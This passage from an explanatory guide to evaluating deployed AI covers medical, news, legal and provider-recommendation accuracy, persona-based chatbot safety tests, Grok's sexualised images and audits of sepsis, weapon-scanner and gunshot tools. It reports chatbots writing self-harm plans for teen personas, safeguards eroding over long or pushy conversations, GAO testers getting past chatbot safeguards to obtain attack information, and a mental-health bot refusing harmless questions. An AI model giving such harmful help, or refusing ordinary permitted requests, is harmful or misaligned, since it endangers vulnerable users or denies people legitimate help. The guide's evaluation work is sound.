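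A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions on a scale from 1 to 9, with three physicians rating each action. Recommending an action with a low rating, such as giving a dangerous drug, counted as an error, and so did leaving out one with a high rating, such as ordering an essential test.

The study's current version includes tests from mid-2026. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was better than no advice. Specialised tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard to notice because an incomplete plan can look complete.

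These rates depend on the grading rules. The AI grader often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it, which makes the systems look worse. But an error counted as severe only if all three physicians had given the action the most extreme rating, which makes the systems look better. The figures measure potential rather than actual harm, since a doctor might correct the plan before the patient is treated.

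Newer models still under-triage when they can answer in their own words. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung problems through their public websites in July 2026. Respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The five-level urgency scale included same-day care, which the scale in the ChatGPT Health test lacked.

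| Chatbot | Acceptable answers | Answers with a major safety error | Under-triage on 50 high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 3.3% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 6.0% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74.0% | 10.0% | 22% |

All the high-risk questions called for immediate emergency care. There were only 50 of them, so the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's 8% runs from about 3% to 19%. The difference between 52% in January and 8% in July doesn't measure progress, because the cases, the scale and the product were all different. When the researchers repeated every question about ten days later, ChatGPT gave consistent clinical advice on 94% of the questions and Grok on 85%.

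### What happens when people ask for themselves

Scripted cases give a chatbot the relevant facts in an orderly form, but a worried person may not know which facts are relevant. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, imagined having the symptoms at home, listed the conditions they thought might be responsible, and decided what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

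The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. This last group, the controls, mostly relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time.

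| Stage | Share that named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 91% to 99% |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a person | 66% to 73% |
| Person's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

Compared with the chatbot users, the controls had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, and only about 43% of answers were right. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, so they were much better at recognising an illness than at judging its urgency.

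The table shows that information got lost at two points. First, people often didn't tell the chatbot things a doctor would have asked about. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, Riddle (2026) reports that Bean told NPR, "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model."

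People also had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. On average, the chatbots mentioned 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. People listed 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

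Tests without real users did not predict these failures. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. When the researchers replaced the participants with AI models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

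The models in this trial are old, since the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. OpenAI told NPR that it had since corrected some of the problems. Newer models may respond with better questions, which would address one of the main causes of failure, but this trial can't show whether they do. The participants also weren't ill, so they had less reason than a frightened patient to read carefully, but also less panic to distract them.

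In a newer study, Wu and colleagues asked 101 physicians to write treatment plans for six cases each, sometimes with GPT-5.4 and sometimes with only conventional resources. The physicians did better with access to AI, unlike the members of the public in the earlier trial. But even the physicians left out many of the chatbot's good suggestions, and their plans scored lower than those that leading models wrote alone. If they had adopted everything the chatbot suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and the chatbot's own.

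### News answers

Testers rely on journalists to judge answers about the news, because news has no equivalent of a clinical guideline. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. They graded more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, and the separation of fact from opinion.

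They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, though not always a false statement. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and included missing sources and sources that didn't support the statement. Major inaccuracies affected 20%. For example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after he had died. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

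The 20% figure therefore measures how often these chatbots got the news wrong, but sourcing errors matter too. If a chatbot attributes an invented statement to the BBC, readers may believe it because they trust the BBC, and may blame the BBC when they learn it is false.

The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, since they compete with chatbots for audiences and want credit for their reporting. They were also judging how chatbots handled their own journalism. The findings may still be right, but they would be more convincing if people outside the broadcasters repeated the grading, especially for matters of judgement such as missing context. The answers date from May and June 2025, so the percentages are for products that have since changed.

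### Legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study led from Stanford University, Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues wrote 202 legal questions to measure how often research tools that lawyers pay for fail. The paper's title comes from the industry's marketing. The tools search a legal database before answering, which their sellers said would prevent or greatly reduce invented material.

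The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. The word usually refers only to made-up content, but the broader definition suits legal work because a real case cited for a point it doesn't support can mislead a court as badly as an invented one.

LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI gave accurate, complete answers to 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on about 17%, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model without a legal database, which hallucinated on 43%.

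Some questions contained a false assumption. For example, the researchers asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in the Supreme Court case that legalised same-sex marriage throughout the United States. She had been in the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI accepted the assumption and added further false information about the case.

The sellers disputed the results. The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool, because Thomson Reuters had not given the researchers access to it. Thomson Reuters objected that they had tested the wrong product for general legal research. It then gave them access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often. The company said its own tests, based on how customers really used the tool, showed about 90% accuracy. LexisNexis said it had promised real linked citations, not perfect answers,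 and that its own data suggested a lower error rate.

Both the 90% and the 42% could be correct, because the researchers deliberately included difficult questions and false assumptions. But a lawyer can't judge the 90% without seeing the questions and grading rules behind it. LexisNexis's distinction is accurate but not very reassuring, because a working link to a real case doesn't guarantee that the case supports the answer. The results are from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current versions of the tools.

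### Recommended doctors and financial advisers

Researchers can check a chatbot's recommendations of professionals against official registers. For *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked models to recommend primary care doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisory firms in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. They searched official registers for each name in the area's main city. They also gave GPT-5.6 Terra the same prompts with web search off and then on to isolate the effect of search.

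| Type of recommendation | Matched a register, search off | Matched a register, search on |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 10.8% | 63.9% |
| Nursing homes | 32.7% | 71.2% |
| Hospitals | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| Financial advisory firms | 44.1% | 51.8% |

An unmatched name may still be real, since a doctor who practises in a suburb, for example, would not match the main city. The large increase for doctors and nursing homes is more informative than any single percentage, because the matching rules stayed the same while only the search setting changed.

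A match can also be a coincidence, since many doctors have common names. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore checked whether the matched doctors worked in primary care, as the prompts specified. In the national register, 13.5% of clinicians work in primary care. Among GPT-5.6 Terra's matched recommendations, the share was 79.9% without search and 97.9% with it, so most of those matches were probably genuine. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, without search. Of the doctors it recommended, 4% matched, and 11.4% of those who matched worked in primary care, about the share expected from random names.

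A recommended professional can exist and still be a poor choice. The registers also record misconduct by advisory firms, including criminal and regulatory cases. When the models answered without search, the share of recommended firms with such a record was up to 3.6 times the share among all registered firms, and firm size didn't explain the difference. With search on, the share fell below that of all registered firms.

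A user may be unable to tell whether a model has searched, because a list produced without search can look just as professional, with full names and street addresses. Nearly half of the unmatched doctors' names from GPT-5.6 Terra without search belonged to a real clinician in another city, so checking only the name could falsely reassure her. Even with search on, only 0.3% of the citations for doctors pointed to government sources, compared with 36% for nursing homes. Running the same set of prompts cost $163 with search and $20 without, which gives companies that build products on these models a reason to leave search off.

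## Testing for unsafe outputs with simulated users

Dieting advice that does most adults little harm can endanger a 13-year-old with an eating disorder. Researchers can't ethically recruit ill children to test how a chatbot responds to them, so they pose as these children, hold planned conversations and rate the replies. They also pose as adults in crisis and as people planning violence.

### Building a persona

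A persona is an invented user with an age, a history and a reason for writing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) describes three, all aged 13: a girl with depression, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy who wants to impress his friends with drink and drugs. The Center, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, based the personas on earlier research and wrote 20 prompts for each.

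*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how safely chatbots respond to teenagers. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which has 106 scenarios. Each scenario sets out an opening message, facts the teenager might reveal later, and what a safe reply should include. An AI model played the teenager, following the outline but adapting each message to the chatbot's last reply. Simulating the teenager let the researchers run 32,555 conversations, each up to 20 exchanges long, with 18 chatbots.

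A simulated teenager may not write like a real one. Clinicians rated the chosen model "very realistic" in only 7 of 12 assessments. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, AI models playing patients got much better results than real people did, so a test with simulated users may be too easy.

### Agreeing on what is unsafe

Raters need written rules because two people can disagree about whether the same reply was dangerous. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had clinicians judge whether a chatbot noticed signs of suicide risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, kept the conversation supportive and respected the limits of AI. The clinicians rated each as best practice, suboptimal, or high in potential for harm. Treating someone as suicidal without any sign of risk counted as suboptimal.

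Three clinicians separately rated each of 90 simulated conversations without knowing which chatbot had taken part. They agreed unanimously on about 75% of the ratings, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. The researchers corrected for this with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

The clinicians' alpha was 0.77, meaning they disagreed 23% as often as chance would predict. An AI judge using the same rules reached 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view, which supports using AI to rate large numbers of conversations. High agreement shows that the raters applied the rules consistently, but the rules could still be wrong. All six clinicians worked for the same company, Spring Health, and clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

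### ChatGPT and the teenage personas

The Center's researchers registered each persona as a 13-year-old and talked to ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o at the time, for up to two hours. Within two minutes, it gave the persona of a depressed girl harmful advice about self-injury, and after 65 minutes it wrote her a suicide plan.

They also sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's programming interface. Of the 1,200 replies, 638 (53%) were harmful, meaning they could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements.

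The 53% figure reflects the choice of prompts more than how often teenagers meet harmful advice. Twenty-four prompts drew no harmful replies in 20 attempts each, while the other 36 drew all 638 harmful replies, at a rate of 89%. The list also mixed plainly dangerous requests with questions that a school health leaflet might answer. But the live conversations are strong evidence that a 13-year-old with an ordinary account could get dangerous help quickly.

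In those conversations, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful reply, compared with 36 through the programming interface, even though the researchers tried each prompt 20 times there. The Center suspected that hidden instructions in the ChatGPT product made it more compliant. The earlier conversation or the researchers' persistence after a refusal could also explain the difference.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) gave the Center's prompts to three newer OpenAI models and to Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. The table shows the share of harmful replies.

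| Model | Self-harm and suicide | Eating disorders | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 54% | 45% |
| Ash | 0.4% | 8.4% | 9.9% |

GPT-5 did better than both of its successors, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. According to Futurism, GPT-5 did much worse in the Center's own retest, giving 63 harmful replies out of 120, more than GPT-4o gave. Different prompts or stricter raters could explain the gap, which is a good reason to compare versions only within one team's results.

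Developers measure this too. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's score on its mental health test, where 1 is best, rose from 0.273 for the August 2025 version to 0.926 for the October version.

In a more recent study by Mock and colleagues, replies from 18 chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety criteria, or 24.9% when the chatbots were told that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. Those instructions cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but the failure rate stayed at 52% for indirect signs of suicide risk and close to 75% for self-harm. The researchers tested the chatbots through programming interfaces, so the companies' own apps may have protections that this test missed.

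### Questions about suicide

In a peer-reviewed study published in August 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research institute RAND tested how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respond to single questions about suicide. They wrote 30 questions, and 13 clinicians rated how much a direct answer to each could help someone hurt themselves. The team asked each chatbot every question 100 times, and two researchers recorded which of the 9,000 replies answered directly, according to PsyPost.

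The 2026 review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* recounts that all three chatbots declined the most dangerous questions, and that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones. *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that they were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. According to 404 Media, the team tested the models in October 2024, so they were already old when the study was published.

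When Stamatis and colleagues repeated the questions, GPT-5.2 almost never answered the most dangerous ones directly, but it directly answered 56% of the next most dangerous group. GPT-5.1 directly answered 79% of that group, and Ash answered none. But Ash also gave direct answers to only 5% of the safest questions, such as requests for public statistics. A test that counts only direct answers to dangerous questions will give a very good score to a chatbot that also refuses harmless requests, such as a student asking for help with homework.

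### Why long conversations give different results

A longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to produce an unsafe reply. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 20 is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. This affects tests that score whole conversations. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), for example, counts a 20-turn conversation as harmful if it contains even one harmful reply.

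Replies can also become less safe as a conversation continues. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three freely downloadable models with a persistent simulated user. The models' first replies were safe 85% to 100% of the time, but only 15% to 44% of their replies were safe by the end of very long conversations.

To find out what causes such changes, Mock and colleagues adapted the paired test. When a chatbot set a limit, they copied the conversation up to that point, then had the teenager accept the limit in one copy and push back in another. Pushing back raised failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the effect appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots.

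Some harm builds up over a conversation without any single reply looking alarming, so a rater who sees one message at a time may miss it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes cycles of reassurance and growing dependence among the ways a conversation can gradually become harmful.

### AI toys

AI toys talk with children who may be too young to recognise bad advice. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several toys in its annual *Trouble in Toyland* report. Kumma, a FoloToy teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o, told the testers where to find dangerous household objects and discussed sexual topics in detail. Its safeguards weakened as the conversations went on.

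The group tested too few toys to estimate how common such failures are, and a small child might never steer a conversation the way an adult tester does. But the toy should have been safe whatever a child said to it, and it wasn't. FoloToy withdrew the bear and put it back on sale within weeks, after what it called a safety review. A newer AI model inside the bear could change the results, so parents would need a retest of the toy itself.

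### People planning violence

In late 2025, the Center and the broadcaster CNN opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios of planned violence, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their replies. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of replies.

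Claude had a good refusal rate in that test, but more determined testers still got harmful information from it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, and that experts confirmed it was viable. Each system's safeguards intervened, but GAO got past them. The information wasn't new, but the chatbots assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months. GAO's results don't show how often a less skilled person would succeed.

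### Sexualised images from Grok

In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was posting its images publicly on the social network X. Researchers studying those images could count what real users had asked for, without having to pose as anyone.

| Who counted | Sexualised images | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | At least 1.8 million, of women | 41% |
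| Center for Countering Digital Hate | About 3 million, of men, women or children | 65% |

According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center classified a sample of 20,000 images with the help of AI, found that 12,995 were sexualised, and applied that proportion to the 4.6 million images Grok had made. The New York Times (2026) called its own figure conservative. The two counts cover different people and slightly different periods, so they don't contradict each other.

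The estimate for children is less certain. The sample contained 101 images that probably showed sexualised children, which scales up to about 23,000. If the sample was random, the margin of error runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could matter as much, since wrongly flagging one image in a thousand would add about 20 to the 101. Even 19,000 images would be abuse on a very large scale. In mid-January, 29% of the images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

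According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center did not examine the prompts or original photographs, or determine whether the people shown had consented. Its total may therefore include images that adults requested of themselves, so it can't be used as a count of victims.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 8–9 January and added technical blocks days later. In February, Reuters reported that its journalists could still get Grok to produce sexualised images from photographs of themselves and one another.

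### Possible harm and ordinary use

The main objection to persona tests is that determined testers draw out behavior most users never see. Stamatis and colleagues tried to measure ordinary use by examining 20,000 real conversations with Ash. An AI judge flagged 800 for possible suicide risk or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed those that Ash's separate safety filter had missed. They found three conversations in which Ash had given no crisis resources, all three about self-harm rather than suicide.

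The researchers report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 in 800. Leaving out the 264 conversations that clinicians had decided involved no risk raises the rate to about 0.56%. This is still a minimum, because no clinician saw the conversations the AI judge did not flag. The audit measured whether users got crisis resources, which is much narrower than whether any reply was harmful. An outsider couldn't repeat the audit without the company's records.

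The objection holds for percentages such as the Center's 53%, but it is much weaker for rare, severe harms, because a small rate can still affect many people. About 1.2 million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to OpenAI figures in eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*. If ChatGPT responded safely to 99% of them, 12,000 people a week would still get an unsafe reply.

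For planned violence, a persistent tester is more realistic than an average customer because the concern is a determined user. The important question is how much the system adds to what an attacker could already find, and GAO's evidence suggests that the main gain is speed. A teenager in distress, by contrast, may ask a dangerous question without trying to defeat any safeguard, so testers can learn more about her case by using ordinary wording.

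### The testers' duties

Reading hundreds of conversations about suicide can distress the people who rate them. Bentley and colleagues gave their raters access to mental health support and limited who could see the conversations. Using AI for the first round of rating also reduces how much people have to read.

Testers also have to decide how much to publish. The Center printed all its prompts, which let Stamatis and colleagues repeat the test but also gave readers a list of requests that had worked. Mock and colleagues published their rating rules and methods but withheld full scenarios and transcripts. GAO's results table doesn't show which chatbot produced which plan. For dangerous material, withholding is the better choice. A tester can give the exact prompts and replies to the developer and vetted researchers, and publish the counts and rating rules.

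The law sets a firmer limit on images. In the United States it is a federal crime to knowingly produce or possess sexual images of children, and there is no general exemption for researchers. A tester can't ask an image generator for such a picture to test its safeguards, because if they fail she will have produced an illegal image. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised bodies run these tests. Without that authority, researchers can test refusals only with lawful requests. They should report any illegal images they find to a hotline such as the Internet Watch Foundation instead of saving them as evidence.

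## Checking sellers' claims against results in use

Once a hospital, school or police force has bought an AI system, testers can compare the seller's claims with how the system performs there. Many claims are too vague to test as written. For example, the claim that a model "catches sepsis early" is probably true for some patients, however the model performs for others. Testers have to restate such a claim with a specific use, population, measure and comparison so that results could prove it wrong.

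| Part of the claim | Testable version of "catches sepsis early" |
|---|---|
| Use | A nurse gets an alert and examines the patient |
| Population | All adults admitted to one hospital in a year |
| Measure | Share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert before treatment starts, and share of alerts that are correct |
| Comparison | What doctors and nurses notice without the software |

Without the comparison, a product can look useful when it only repeats what staff already know.

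External validation means testing a predictive model on people whose data the developer did not use to build it. Models often perform worse in these tests. The new patients may have more illnesses than the developer's, or the condition the model predicts may be rarer among them. The developer's own test may also have used data that already revealed the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

### Epic's sepsis model

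In sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection damages its organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic, which sells medical-record software, offers a model that updates each hospital patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version.

Epic described the model's performance by its area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks people by risk. To calculate it, a tester compares every patient who got sepsis with every patient who didn't. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the patient with sepsis had the higher score, with ties counting as half. Suppose two patients with sepsis scored 8 and 4, and three without it scored 5, 3 and 2. The 8 is higher than all three of those scores and the 4 is higher than two, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The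 curve in the name plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible alert threshold.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an external validation that found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays at the university's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the results were:

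| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays and 33% of those with sepsis, and 12% of its flags were correct. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model did better than chance but still missed two-thirds of those cases. Doctors had noticed many of the patients it missed, and Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the missed patients still received antibiotics in time.

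#### Why Epic's figure was higher

Singh blamed the gap mainly on Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide who had it, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. Singh said this definition was not the one that matters to patients, but he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

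A later study measured how much the model depended on what doctors had already done. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, the order goes into the patient's record, and a model that uses the record can raise its score in response. The new score may be right, but the doctor learns nothing from it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how researchers recalculated the AUC for 77,000 hospital patients using only scores from before certain events.

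| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

By the last measure, the model was barely better than a coin toss at the point when a warning would have been most useful.

In a comparison of nine hospitals, the model also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Very ill people often have a fast pulse or abnormal blood tests for other reasons, which makes sepsis harder to pick out.

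#### Epic's reply

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic responded to the 2021 study by saying it had used a hypothetical set-up. The company said a threshold of 6 suited a team that wanted to check many patients, and ward staff would use a higher one. It also said hospitals have to tune the model before use, and that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

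The argument about the threshold is weak. Jercich notes that a threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms only by missing more cases. The AUC of 0.63 covers all thresholds, so choosing a different one can't improve it. The 183 patients are a benefit if the alerts would have led to faster treatment, but staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

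Better evidence for Epic's sepsis warning system came from a hospital that randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients to standard care with or without the system. Epic (2021) reports that patients treated with the system got antibiotics faster and had better outcomes. According to the hospital's own account in AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, staff had also redesigned their response to sepsis, and the alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors. The trial therefore supports the whole arrangement in that emergency department, but it doesn't show that turning on the alerts alone would help another hospital.

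#### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the original on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four US health systems. The researchers set each version's threshold so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

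| | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised model did better at every site. It also kept an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the test that the original had failed. Some of this accuracy may be artificial. Staff could see the new alerts and may have ordered more cultures and antibiotics in response, and the study used those orders as part of its definition of sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

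Two of the sites show the effect of the base rate. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the model flagged 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 12% at a university hospital in Oregon. But only 20% of the flags in Cleveland were correct, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients. A hospital can't use the AUC alone to work out what share of its flags will be correct.

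The AUC also depends on which patients the tester includes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the revised model on 198,494 visits to a Massachusetts hospital group, whose staff did not see the scores. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis. Under the definition Epic used to build the model, it was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, and scoring them lower than patients with sepsis raises the overall AUC a lot.

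Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared two ways of measuring the revised model's accuracy at three Boston-area hospitals. Most studies give each patient one score, the highest of the relevant period, which ignores many false alerts from earlier in the stay. Measured that way, the model had an AUC of 0.86. When the researchers tested, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one.

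Unlike the other two teams, Tuttle and colleagues used the version without local training, so Epic had a point about tuning. But Wong and colleagues tested locally trained models and still found that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis within 12 hours. The evidence supports using the revised model as a prompt for a quick check, provided the hospital first tests it on its own patients. None of the three studies measured whether using the model saves lives.

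### Weapon scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of falsely advertising that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items, with fewer false alarms than metal detectors and 70% lower labour costs. A tester can easily check the detection claim by carrying known weapons through a scanner and counting the alarms.

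A centre at the University of Southern Mississippi tested Evolv's weapons scanner at a stadium in Ohio in 2021. NBC Chicago reports that Evolv published a favourable 25-page report and withheld a 52-page version, which someone later released by mistake. According to the longer version, the scanner caught most guns but only 58% of knives, and missed two very small handguns on two passes.

Evolv had called the centre a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv helped to design the experiment and worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, according to the *Concurring Statement* by Ferguson (2024), then an FTC commissioner. If this is true, the test fails even the minimum definition of independence, because the seller influenced the conclusions.

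Any detector can catch more weapons if its operators accept more false alarms. The FTC said that in October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of all unarmed students, a school of 1,000 would have to search about 500 people every morning, which would remove most of the promised savings in staff.

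New York's police tried the scanners at 20 subway stations in summer 2024, although Evolv's chief executive had warned against using them in subways, according to City & State (2024). ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. About one alarm in 11 was for a knife, and police would not say whether any of the knives were illegal.

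Finding no guns in the pilot is weak evidence for the Legal Aid Society's claim that it was "objectively a failure". If one rider in 10,000 carries a gun, even a perfect scanner would find none in 2,749 scans about three times out of four. Riders could also refuse to be scanned, so anyone with a gun could avoid detection. City Hall said the scanners had acted as a deterrent, according to amNewYork, but the police published nothing that could show this. The pilot measured false alarms reasonably well, but it could not measure sensitivity because nobody searched the riders who set off no alarm. Evolv did not respond to questions about the results.

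Evolv settled the FTC case, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, the company said that the FTC had questioned its past marketing and "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products. That is hard to accept, because the complaint alleged that the scanners failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the allegation was true.

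### Gunshot detection

ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses outdoor microphones to detect and locate gunfire. Software and human reviewers judge each sound before the company alerts the police. SoundThinking has advertised an accuracy of 97%, but city auditors have reported much lower figures.

Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that officers had recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Excluding the about 8,300 alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9%. In New York, the city comptroller's 2024 audit found that officers confirmed 122 of 940 alerts in June 2023 as shootings, or 13%. They judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm the other 771.

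The company and the auditors counted different things. SoundThinking's figure depends on customers reporting errors, so an alert can count as correct if officers find nothing and no one reports an error. The auditors counted only alerts with evidence of gunfire. SoundThinking argues, reasonably, that someone can fire a gun and leave before the police arrive without hitting anyone or dropping a cartridge case. The true share of alerts caused by gunfire is therefore probably between 9% and 97%, a range too wide to help a city decide whether to buy the system.

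Police could run a better test by firing guns at known places and times to measure how many shots the microphones catch, then playing recordings of fireworks to measure false alarms. An auditor could also check how often officers find evidence after an ordinary emergency call about gunfire. If that share is also about 10%, the low confirmation rate is better evidence that gunfire is hard to confirm than that ShotSpotter is inaccurate.

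A city that buys gunshot detection to reduce violence needs to measure whether shootings fall, because a system can detect gunfire accurately without preventing it. Eric Piza and colleagues studied the technology in Chicago and Kansas City and found that police collected more ballistic evidence, but found no reduction in shootings.

### Crime-location prediction

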